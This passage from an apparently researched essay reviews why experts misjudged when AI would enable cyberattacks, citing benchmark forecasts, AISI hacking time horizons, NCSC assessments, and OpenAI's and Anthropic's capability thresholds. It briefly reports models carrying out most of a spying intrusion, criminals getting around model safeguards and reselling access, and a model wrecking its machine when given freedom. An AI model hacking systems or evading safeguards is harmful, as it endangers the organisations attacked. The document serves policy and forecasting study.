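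A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and from these explanations Epoch AI guessed at two reasons why the Cybench forecast was wrong. Many respondents had said that the benchmark was hard without working out where the existing trend would lead. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Someone who expected this could predict a low published score and still believe that models would become excellent hackers.

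The Cybench forecast is also less unusual than it first appeared. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was 66.3%, about six points above the median forecast. That score was later corrected to 72.6%, almost 13 points above the median, so the respondents also underestimated progress on ordinary computer use. They overestimated progress on software repair by seven points.

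The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that autonomy would, and both did. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. The 40% forecast for the fourth category, persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

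The Brier scores for these three forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would have scored. Three questions about one company are far too few to show that the respondents had no skill, but these forecasts were clearly less impressive than those for most of the benchmarks. The cybersecurity question was also easier than it sounds, since a model could move from low to medium and still be mediocre at hacking.

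The respondents' largest error was about AI companies' revenue rather than security. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised the forecast to about $19 billion at most.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

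A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so it is awkward to extrapolate once models do well. A time horizon partly avoids this problem by measuring the length of task a model can complete. Researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each of many tasks, then have the model attempt them all. The model usually succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a curve to its success rate and find the task length at which it succeeds, say, 80% of the time.

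AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it should succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. This figure applies only to similar tasks and to a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare old and new models.

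If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(t / d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, d, at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second, so the revision shortened a forecast of this kind by 16 months.

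Models soon outpaced even the faster rate. Mythos Preview, announced that April, completed all six of AISI's tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task would take 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure the limit of the models' abilities. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

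AISI's estimate of the trend before those models was fairly robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But the trend depends on the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. A forecaster who used the longer record, normally the more careful choice, would have expected much slower progress.

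A model's measured ability also depends on how much computing it may use. GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks half the time with two million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks half the time with ten million. That increase is nearly 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate, so two evaluators who set different token limits could disagree by that much about how advanced the same model was.

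An earlier estimate shows that a forecast can look right about how fast horizons grow and still be far off about how long they are. Peters (2025) reports in *Extending cyber task horizons* that in June 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. That doubling time was close to AISI's later figure. Extrapolating from it to February 2026 gives a horizon of 18 minutes, but Lyptus measured about three hours for Opus 4.6, released that month. The two studies used different tasks, and Peters gave the models only a single shot, so most of the gap may come from the method. Even so, anyone who had planned defences around the 18-minute figure would have badly underestimated what the models could do.

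Later measurements suggest that the models of spring 2026 were only months ahead of the trend. Ho combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. In July AISI said those two models' advances were among the largest it had seen. It also found that GLM-5.2, the best open model it had tested, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. A forecaster who relied on the earlier gap would therefore have overestimated how much time defenders had.

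Anthropic made a similar mistake about its competitors, even though it had the most capable model. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic estimated that another developer would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Within weeks, GPT-5.5, from its main rival OpenAI, came close to Mythos on AISI's tests, though it was still some way behind on Ho's index. The estimate may therefore have been only slightly too long, depending on what "similar" means.

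### What the NCSC expected

The NCSC published two assessments that show what security experts expected once they had seen language models. Both use a standard scale on which words such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly" stand for ranges of probability, so they are easier to score than most of the earlier forecasts.

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. It described more advanced uses of AI in attacks as "unlikely to be realised before 2025". This forecast held up, since the known cases of attackers using AI for most of an intrusion date from summer 2025 onwards.

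The NCSC's reasoning was weaker. It thought that "training AI on quality data will remain crucial" to 2025, and that sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain restricted to attackers with such data, expertise and money. The extortionist of 2025 needed only an ordinary commercial model. Buchanan's team in 2020 and the Finnish study in 2022 had also treated data as a major obstacle, but the NCSC had less excuse, because ChatGPT had been public for more than a year by the time the NCSC wrote. It had also noticed that public models largely removed the need for attackers to build their own tools for simple work such as spear phishing, but it saw only a "realistic possibility" that the same would happen for other work over time.

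The NCSC also rated how much AI would help different attackers with each stage of an attack. For moving through a victim's network, it expected "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for novices. Those ratings were probably too low, given how much of the Chinese spying campaign Claude carried out. The NCSC expected novices to benefit significantly in phishing, which fits the experiments better.

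Like Musser and Garriott, the NCSC assumed there would be no major breakthrough. That assumption is harder to use as an excuse for its forecast, because the NCSC defined such a breakthrough as AI with a transformative impact on society, and the better models of 2025 hardly met that description.

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would have to stay involved. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, since no model had completed any of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles until the month before. Eleven months after the report, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

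Whether the judgement failed depends on what "development" meant. If the OpenAI models' success on Zero Energy counts as an advanced attack, somebody developed one before 2027. If the judgement was about criminals or spies using AI to attack a well-defended organisation without human involvement, no publicly known case has refuted it. If "unlikely" meant 30%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49 on the first reading, which is poor, and 0.09 on the second, which is good.

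The NCSC did better on the rest of the May 2025 assessment. It expected the most important advance to come from AI that finds and exploits software flaws, and more attacks to use existing methods rather than new ones. Martin reported that in November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The assessment had also predicted that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and repurpose commercial security-testing tools. The attackers of autumn 2026 did something very similar with Artex and resold access to models.

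The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely". The warning was too general to plan around, but it was consistent with the other probabilities. The NCSC gave only a "remote chance" to everyone having AI for defence by 2027, but it called fully automated attacks "unlikely", which implies a higher probability.

The agency has since taken a more urgent tone. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus" for all organisations. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a news item from a company that sells security services, reports the NCSC's view that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. The NCSC's own assessment of May 2025 is from that period.

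The NCSC's newer forecasts mostly run to 2028. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, Horne expected hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" by 2028. The rise in AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses in autumn 2026 may mean that this is happening early, but he gave no number to check this against. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that he added in November that Britain was likely to face such attacks by 2028. These two-year forecasts are hard to reconcile with the joint June warning from the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

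### A general error and a smaller one in security

There is no clear evidence that security experts had a blind spot of their own. If they did, AI should have improved faster at hacking than at comparable work, or outsiders should have predicted hacking better than they predicted other things. AISI calculates from measurements by the research organisation METR that time horizons for ordinary software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months for hacking. Someone who had correctly forecast how well models would write software would therefore have been nearly right about hacking without knowing much about security. Outsiders in the AI Digest survey did worse on the security benchmark than on any other.

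People sometimes overestimate AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed predictions about 2025 from the preceding years and found that most had expected too much. The review warns of a selection effect, since people who publish bold predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a July 2021 review of 64 settled questions about AI on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards predicting faster progress than happened. The Metaculus review predates Minerva, so it does not cover the period when forecasters were most surprised.

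Inexperience with language models therefore explains much of why forecasters misjudged what AI would be able to do. The 2021 forecasters expected progress on MATH three years later than it came. People who had seen better models were close on most benchmarks within a year or two, and those who extrapolated recent trends in 2026 were wrong by months. But Hypermind's forecasters failed a second time even after seeing better models.

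The evidence for an additional error specific to security is weaker. It comes from one benchmark, where some forecasters were partly predicting what companies would publish, and from two assessments in which the NCSC was slow to recognise what general models could do inside a network. AISI's surprise at its own test results is further evidence, but AISI studies hacking more closely than most people study anything in AI, so its errors may just be better documented.

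All these comparisons are about what AI would be able to do, usually a year or two ahead. They can't show whether outsiders would have predicted when criminals would start using AI better than the Finnish study, which was roughly right about phishing. They also leave out privacy. Neither Steinhardt's contest nor the AI Digest survey asked when a model would be able to identify the author of an anonymous post.

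## Which errors explain the misses

Inexperience with language models explains why many forecasters were surprised, but not why the same people could be about right on one attack and wrong by years on another. In December 2022, Aksela and colleagues forecast when AI would enable phishing, research on people, the discovery of software flaws, and attack campaigns planned by the AI itself. They did well on everything except the campaigns, which came more than two years earlier than they expected.

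### Errors in both directions

The company polls of 2017 and 2019 suggested that attackers would use AI much earlier than they did. Experts expected the use of AI inside a victim's network too late, and Musser and Garriott, who expected gradual gains for defenders, also predicted too slow a change. Experts said almost nothing about when AI would be able to unmask forum users. A general underestimate of AI does not explain this pattern, because experts were not late in predicting its use in phishing.

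Some of the successful forecasts were partly luck. Aksela and colleagues thought attackers would not use AI to research people before December 2024, because the technology wasn't ready. GPT-4 could infer personal facts from comments by October 2023, but attackers seem to have been slow to use AI this way. Developers' reports show them researching victims with it by early 2025. The attackers' delay roughly offset the forecast's mistake about the technology. A forecaster who judged the technology correctly and assumed attackers would use it at once would have named 2023 and probably done worse.

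No such delay hid the mistake about whole intrusions, because criminals and spies were using AI for most of the work from the summer of 2025, before any model could finish one of AISI's simulated attacks unaided.

### A separate tool for each step

Aksela and colleagues put together a set of tools to show how AI might support an attack from start to finish. One program would solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and a chatbot would contact employees. SNAP_R would write the phishing messages, and Shellphish's 2016 program would look for flaws. Another tool would guess passwords from the victim's interests, and planning software would choose a route through the network. To pick out files worth stealing, the attacker would retrain a model built to recognise explicit images.

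This was a sensible list of what existed, and it also shows that the experts' predicted dates assumed each step needed its own system. They expected automated campaigns to take longer than phishing partly because there were "no legitimate models that could be repurposed for malicious applications" of that kind. Three years later, attackers were using one general model for most of these steps.

If this assumption caused the errors, forecasts should be worst for the attacks that were furthest from any existing tool. The results roughly fit this pattern. The forecast was good for phishing, for which SNAP_R and GPT-3 already existed, and poor for self-planned campaigns, for which there was almost nothing. But this test covers only four attacks from one study, and the timing of difficult attacks may be harder to predict for other reasons.

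Better evidence comes from how researchers later built hacking agents. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, reviewed two years of work on using language models for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with permission to find their weaknesses. The projects all used general models rather than models trained specially for security. Developers had kept most of the specialised models private, and the published ones lacked abilities such as operating other software. The earliest paper in the review, from July 2023, included an attack on a single machine. By February 2025, Happe and other colleagues had general models attacking a realistic company network without giving them extra knowledge about hacking, although the results varied from run to run.

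Even the software around a model can become too specialised. Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher behind the 2025 work on the economics of exploits, gave two examples on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, in *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026). In November 2024 he began an experiment in which a model could edit only six files and run three commands, because with more freedom it would wreck the machine. When he used newer models in the same set-up in 2026, they tried to run jobs in the background while reading code, and his restrictions hindered them. He also recalled a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 40% with the benchmark creators' software and about 92% with Anthropic's ordinary programming agent.

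Specialised tools still help. All seven finalists in DARPA's 2025 contest used fuzzers, and Carlini compared work on such tools to game development in the 1990s, when developers tuned their programs for the processors of the day. They needed the speed to sell a game that year, even though the next processor would make the tuning unnecessary. Forecasters could reasonably expect attackers to want specialised tools, but they wrongly treated the tools as a requirement, so an attack looked years away if no tool for it existed.

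The assumption does not fit every document, since Aksela and colleagues expected attackers to adapt general text generators for phishing. It also explains little about the unmasking of forum users, because there were hardly any forecasts about it.

### Data that attackers did not need

Forecasters who expected a specialised system usually also worried about the specialised data needed to train it. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that a "lack of data from which to learn is a recurring problem" in hacking. Mirsky and colleagues sorted attacks by whether the attacker would train the model inside or outside the victim's organisation and by where he would run it, which left out attackers who rent a model without training one.

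The 2020 study contained evidence against its own argument. Buchanan and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could copy an author's style from a few examples, which an attacker might get by writing to the company and waiting for a reply. Yet they concluded that a large spear phishing campaign "would seem to need access to emails" from inside the target organisation. They may have thought that imitating one writer was much easier than imitating a whole office's habits, but their finding about GPT-3 still weakened that conclusion.

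There was also good reason to worry that AI would lack data for attacks inside a network, since an attacker cannot practise on a network he has never seen. But Happe and Cito point out that company networks are much alike. More than 90% of the world's 1,000 largest companies use the same Microsoft system, Active Directory, to control who can log in to what. Penetration testers apply what they learned at one company to the next, and much of their work is recognising familiar mistakes. A model trained on thousands of pages about those mistakes can do the same. Happe and Cito offer this as speculation, based partly on Happe's 13 years as a penetration tester, but it fits what the agents of 2025 and 2026 did.

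The same reasoning applies to software flaws. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, describes models as already containing "the complete library of documented 'bug classes'". Programmers had spent decades writing that library for each other, so nobody had to assemble it for attackers.

This error appears in forecasts of phishing, flaw-finding and intrusions, and the NCSC was still making it in January 2024, when it expected good training data to be crucial. The error explains forecasts about identifying anonymous authors less well. A model that has never read anything by a particular person still needs a sample of their writing, so for most people data is as much of an obstacle as it was in 2012.

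### Learning by trial and error

Buchanan and colleagues thought reinforcement learning had the potential for "the most operational impact over the medium-to-long term". It had mastered Go and StarCraft II, and moving through a network resembles a game with hidden information. But a program that learns by trial and error needs an environment to train in. If a realistic simulation requires detailed knowledge of the target's network, the attacker may have to break in first to get it. This obstacle helped push back the expected date.

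Language models avoided the problem because they could start from what people had written about networks, but they did not fully replace reinforcement learning. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, explained that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model r1 by giving an existing language model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever led to correct answers. The bet was partly right about the method but wrong about the starting point, because developers had applied the technique that security researchers were watching to a model that could already read.

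Neural fuzzing was a narrower bet, and the podcast shows why it missed so much. Many file formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file, which lets a program reject damaged copies. A fuzzer that changes one byte usually makes the checksum wrong, so the program discards the file before reaching the flaw. A language model can read the code that performs the check, write a few lines to calculate the right number, and go on to test the code past the check. Carlini also described a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that appeared only when a video had exactly 65,535 frames. The model could find this condition by reading the code, whereas a fuzzer would have had to reach that frame count by trial and error.

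Most of the 500 flaws that Anthropic announced in February 2026 came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Carlini and his colleagues chose these projects so that nobody could say the code was untested. The results are good evidence that language models find flaws that ordinary fuzzers miss, but weaker evidence that they find flaws neural fuzzers would miss, because nobody had spent comparable sums on running neural fuzzers on the same code.

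### A claim that was already out of date

Most of these mistakes were about the future, but one was about what AI could already do. Aksela and colleagues wrote that AI generators "struggle at generating valid content under strong formatting constraints", and gave machine language, code and network packets as examples. By December 2022 programmers could subscribe to GitHub Copilot, which routinely produced working code.

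The authors may have been thinking of the image and voice generators they discussed in the same passage. That would make their claim more defensible, but it would also mean they left out the kind of generator that mattered. They used the claim to help explain why they thought attacks that adapt themselves and plan their own campaigns were more than five years away.

The error is easy to establish and probably had a limited effect on the forecast. They gave several other reasons for the same date, including the size of the models and the danger of setting off alarms, so they might still have written "more than five years" without the sentence about code.

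### New attacks, old attacks and contented criminals

Experts may have looked for new kinds of attack and overlooked cheaper versions of old ones. Mirsky and colleagues, for example, warned of "attacks that were not possible before", and Aksela and colleagues of "completely new capabilities that attackers did not have before". But when Happe and Cito read the misuse reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to mid-2025, they found attackers using models to speed up their work, not to invent methods.

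But the quotations don't fairly represent the documents they come from. Mirsky and colleagues listed coverage, speed and success as the attacker's reasons for using AI, and the first two are about doing more of the same. The Finnish study began its list of benefits with speed and scale. Brundage and colleagues based their 2018 argument on Herley's trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring each attack. Security researchers knew that AI would make old attacks cheaper, but they seldom estimated what an attack cost or when that cost would fall below what a victim was worth to the attacker. In the formula that Mirsky and colleagues used, experts rate profit from 1 to 7, which cannot show when an attack becomes profitable.

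The criticism fits privacy research better. Sweeney, and later Narayanan and Shmatikov, proved that a few facts could identify people, but they did not track how much effort this took, and that effort was what protected forum users.

Some experts also argued that attackers had no reason to change. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that most attackers "will not have an obvious need to augment their operations with machine learning" because ordinary automation already worked. Aksela and colleagues agreed that criminals would have "little motivation to use AI" while their existing methods still made money.

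This prediction held for several years, which explains why the polls were too early and why phishing reports did not jump in 2023. It stopped holding around 2025 because the new tools had become cheap and easy to install, and even a criminal who is satisfied with his income may accept a way to earn more for less work. Ordinary attacks were still as effective as before, and the AI agents of autumn 2026 mostly got in through old weaknesses that a person could also have used.

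Buchanan and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that their conclusion might change if current methods became less effective "or machine learning techniques become more accessible". Their argument was therefore sound, but only until such a change happened, and nobody knew when that would be. It also covered only people who were already attackers, because somebody who had never been able to break into a company had no working method to be satisfied with. Whether newcomers carried out many of the attacks in 2026 is unknown, so their part in the change is conjecture.

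### Where researchers were looking

Perhaps the experts were focused on attacks against AI systems, for example with altered images. For years, much of the research on AI and security was about such attacks. Mirsky and colleagues remarked in 2021 on how much of this work there had been, and wrote their paper partly to draw attention to what attackers could do with AI.

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025.

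| Subject | Share of papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of a model's training data | 48.4% | 640 |
| Keeping users' data from the company that runs the model, or from anyone who breaks into it | 43.6% | 576 |
| Inferring personal facts from text or pictures | 5.8% | 77 |
| Leaks through agents, prompts and retrieved documents | 2.0% | 26 |
| Gathering scattered public information about a person | 0.2% | 3 |

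Mireshghallah and Li argue that research has concentrated far too much on what models memorise. Their figures support this, but less strongly than the often-quoted 92% suggests, because that number combines the top two rows of their table. Training data alone accounts for just under half of the papers. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) also calls training data the main focus of current work, but cites only one source for this.

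The smallest counts are unreliable. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers and agreed with a human on 96% of a sample of 50. At that rate it would have misplaced about 53 of the 1,322 papers, far more than the three in the bottom row. The choice of papers also affected the result. The authors left out older methods such as logistic regression and looked for papers about the privacy of AI systems, so some work on using software to identify people would not have qualified. The number of papers also grew strongly over the decade, so many came after the forecasts whose errors they are supposed to explain.

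Correcting for these problems would not close the gap between 92% and 8%. The neglected 8% includes work on identifying anonymous people from their writing, the attack that privacy experts gave the least warning of. Even within that 8%, the authors found that work before 2024 mostly dealt with the numerical representations inside AI systems rather than with a stranger reading someone's posts.

Low expectations of AI may have led to the misplaced attention, rather than the other way round. On the podcast, Carlini said that for a long time the only security work you could do with machine learning models was to attack them, because they were "too dumb" to help with anything else. If so, researchers studied how to fool models because the models were weak, and their neglect of what models could do was as much a result of low expectations as a cause of them. Mireshghallah and Li suggest another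 explanation. Large communities had formed around techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individual records, and they kept producing papers on the problems those techniques could solve. Both accounts are plausible, and we can't tell which is right by counting papers.

A lack of attention also doesn't explain the misses on software flaws. DARPA ran a public contest on finding such flaws in 2016, and the forecasters all discussed the subject but still underestimated the scale.

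### Crying wolf

There is almost no evidence that earlier false alarms made experts too sceptical of later warnings, though they could have, since respondents in two polls had predicted AI attacks within a year and few came. Buchanan and colleagues did complain of hype, but they based their caution on data, complexity and attackers being content with existing methods, and did not mention earlier false alarms.

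Later authors took the polls seriously. Mirsky and colleagues cited the Forrester survey to show that "most organizations" saw offensive AI as an imminent threat, although the figure was 49%. Aksela and colleagues cited it to show that decision-makers were worried. If anything, the polls seem to have made people more alarmed. Some people may have privately discounted the polls, which few would put in writing, but for now that is conjecture.

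### "Fun toys"

Carlini's change of view is the best-documented case of an expert misjudging language models. He had made his name by breaking AI systems. According to *fun toys* (2026), a blog post about him, his early work hid voice commands in noise so that a phone would carry them out without its owner hearing them. Looking back in March 2025 on talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021, Carlini wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He had thought language models were "fun toys to play around with" but had "no practical real world utility".

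He kept this opinion after GPT-2, GPT-3, and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that could explain jokes. He held it because it seemed obvious to him that a program trained to predict the next word would become incoherent after a few paragraphs. He was also fairly sure that it would never form an internal picture of the world, and so would remain a simple statistical predictor. He changed his mind when the models became useful in his own work.

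He took about four years to go from seeing the models as "fun toys" to calling them better vulnerability researchers than himself, not under two years as the blog post says. He expressed the toy view in talks from 2018 to 2021 and held it at least until PaLM in 2022, and he made the comparison with himself in March 2026. He also qualified that comparison. He thought he would still beat the model if both had equal time on 300 lines of self-contained code, but he couldn't read every file in the Linux kernel.

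Carlini was studying the latest AI models, but he mistakenly took what they couldn't do yet as a sign of what they would never do. His case does not quite match the usual explanation, that experts judged AI by outdated models. He told the podcast that he "didn't want to believe" scaling models up would work, but that this had turned out to be true.

Other people did rely on old impressions. Aksela and colleagues described code generation as it had been a few years earlier. Open-source maintainers had good reason in 2025 to regard AI security reports as rubbish, but someone who last checked that summer would have been badly wrong within a year. In spring 2026, Willison quoted one person who handled such reports as saying that an "AI slop tsunami" had become a "plain security report tsunami", with many reports "really good".

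Carlini's memory is limited evidence, even though he has his old talks to check it against. He joined Anthropic a week after the 2025 post, so in 2026 he was praising his employer's models. But his admission is consistent with the forecasts about mathematics contests, in which people who could see GPT-3 fail at competition problems expected models to take years to improve. Neither his admission nor those forecasts explain the errors of 2018, because experts then had no model like GPT-3 to misjudge.

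### Was it foreseeable?

Anybody who knows that language models succeeded can easily find signs of it in 2020. Carlini counters this hindsight with the history of space travel. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. A sensible person in the mid-1960s could have predicted a base on the moon. Within about five years the share had halved, and no one has walked on the moon since 1972. If AI funding had collapsed in 2023, the cautious forecasts would look wise today. Forecasters could also remember that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, promised in the 1970s that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years.

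Only errors that experts could have found at the time should count, and two of them were easy to find. Copilot was already on sale when the Finnish study questioned whether AI could write valid code, and the document that raised concerns about collecting emails also included GPT-3's ability to imitate a writer from a few examples. Expecting reinforcement learning to arrive first should not count, because it was a reasonable prediction in 2020, even though it proved wrong.

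Selection bias is a more serious objection. A study of why experts misjudged AI will collect misjudgements, and Carlini is a well-known example because he admitted his mistake in public. People who were quietly right, or who are still wrong, are harder to find. One remedy is to score a whole document instead of picking sentences from it. Aksela and colleagues made seven forecasts that can be compared with events. Their dates for social engineering, research on people and software flaws were about right. The spread to less skilled attackers seems to be happening earlier than forecast, and the date for autonomous malware has not yet arrived. It is unclear whether states went first. Only the forecast for self-planned campaigns was plainly wrong. By this count, the experts failed on one important question rather than in general, which a list of their worst sentences would not show.

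Vague wording also affects how accurate the forecasts appear. Buchanan and colleagues could hardly be wrong when they wrote that for some parts of hacking "machine learning techniques may never matter". Such wording can make forecasters look more accurate than their real expectations were, or less accurate if a critic reads "someday" as "not soon". It can't explain the errors in forecasts that gave dates.

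The size and timing of the jump were mostly impossible to foresee. No forecast before ChatGPT gave a date for cheap unmasking or a number of flaws that AI would find, and even a specialist with access to the newest models thought they were toys. The direction was easier to foresee. By the end of 2021, GPT-3's phishing emails and Codex's programs together gave forecasters good reason to move several dates forward, though they couldn't have known how far.

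### Who got it right

Several people foresaw important parts of what happened. Brundage and colleagues were right in 2018 about the economics, and their rule that AI does well where success is quick to check pointed to software flaws. The experts questioned by Mirsky and colleagues ranked exploit development, social engineering and information gathering as the three most threatening groups of AI abilities. Happe and Cito judged in 2025 that the Mirsky paper's predictions in all three areas had come true. That is a little generous, because the experts ranked the threats without predicting when they would arrive. Aksela and colleagues noticed that software companies would pay for AI that finds bugs, and that attackers could then use it.

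In these successful forecasts, the forecasters asked what an attack cost, whether a machine could detect success, and who else would want the same tool. They didn't need to know which kind of AI would become dominant. The failed forecasts relied more on the limits of a particular technique. With so few cases, this difference may be coincidence, and the Finnish study contains both kinds of reasoning.

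Carlini and colleagues used the same economic reasoning in May 2025, when much better models were available. They predicted that AI would soon make it worthwhile for attackers to look for thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users, instead of one difficult flaw in a product with millions. Within a year, AI had found thousands of flaws. However, the best-documented finds were by defenders in widely used software, so the prediction that criminals would profit from flaws in obscure products remains unproven.

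### Ranking the explanations

The ranking below orders the errors by the strength of the evidence that they shaped the forecasts, not by how much harm they did.

| Explanation | Fits | Does not fit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers must gather data and train their own models | Reasoning about phishing, flaws and intrusions | Authors a model has never read | Strong: stated repeatedly from 2020 to 2024, and later attacks did without it |
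| Each attack needs a specialised system | Flaws, intrusions, research on people | Phishing | Strong |
| AI cannot write valid code | Self-planned campaigns | Everything else | Strong that it was wrong, weak that it changed a date |
| Present weaknesses of models taken as lasting | Intrusions, scale of flaw-finding | Forecasts from 2018 | Moderate: Carlini's account and the forecasting contests |
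| Reinforcement learning or neural fuzzing would lead | Intrusions, flaws | Phishing, privacy | Moderate: both later played a part |
| Satisfied attackers will not change | Intrusions since 2025 | Slow adoption before 2025, which it predicted correctly | Moderate |
| Nobody tracked the falling cost | Unmasking | Brundage and colleagues on phishing | Moderate for the silence, conjecture for its effect |
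| Research attention was elsewhere | Unmasking | Software flaws | Good counts, but the causal link is conjecture |
| Experts looked for new attacks | A few sentences | Most of the documents those sentences come from | Weak |
| False alarms made experts sceptical | No clear case | Later authors who cited the polls | Conjecture |

The top two explanations are closely related, and a critic could treat them as one, but an expert could assume that attackers needed special data without assuming that they needed a special system. Buchanan and colleagues, for example, imagined an attacker who takes a general text generator and trains it further on stolen emails. The data assumption ranks slightly higher because it appears in more documents and because the NCSC repeated it more than a year after ChatGPT had made it doubtful.

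## What the record implies for forecasting dangerous capability thresholds

AI developers now face the same forecasting problem with their own models. Several have promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they define in advance. Safeguards take time to build, so to have them ready, a developer has to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

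### How two developers draw the line

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In May 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The rewritten version defines two levels of capability, High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

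The rule for Critical models requires much more foresight than the rule for High models. OpenAI can finish training a High model, test it, and hold it back while engineers work on the safeguards. But a model may become Critical partway through training, and by the time a test shows this, OpenAI has already been running it without the required safeguards. An online analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the new text did not yet specify what OpenAI would do at the Critical level.

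OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only the goal.

Anthropic has changed its approach more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. That policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer in testing. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible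 Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a judgment that depends on an unstated forecast.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one for AI that automates research. None covers cyberattacks. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when a model is significantly more capable. It has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do. This approach is more realistic about forecasting than the fixed buffer was, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

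Neither policy has a threshold for unmasking pseudonymous people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to dangers someone has already named and can measure. Both companies reserve these policies for the most severe harms, so they may have left privacy out on purpose. Even so, their thresholds would not have caught the attack that experts gave the least warning of.

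### From low to Critical in twenty months

Around the start of 2025, when the AI Digest survey opened, OpenAI rated its models' cybersecurity risk as low, the lowest of the four levels it then used. It later rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical.

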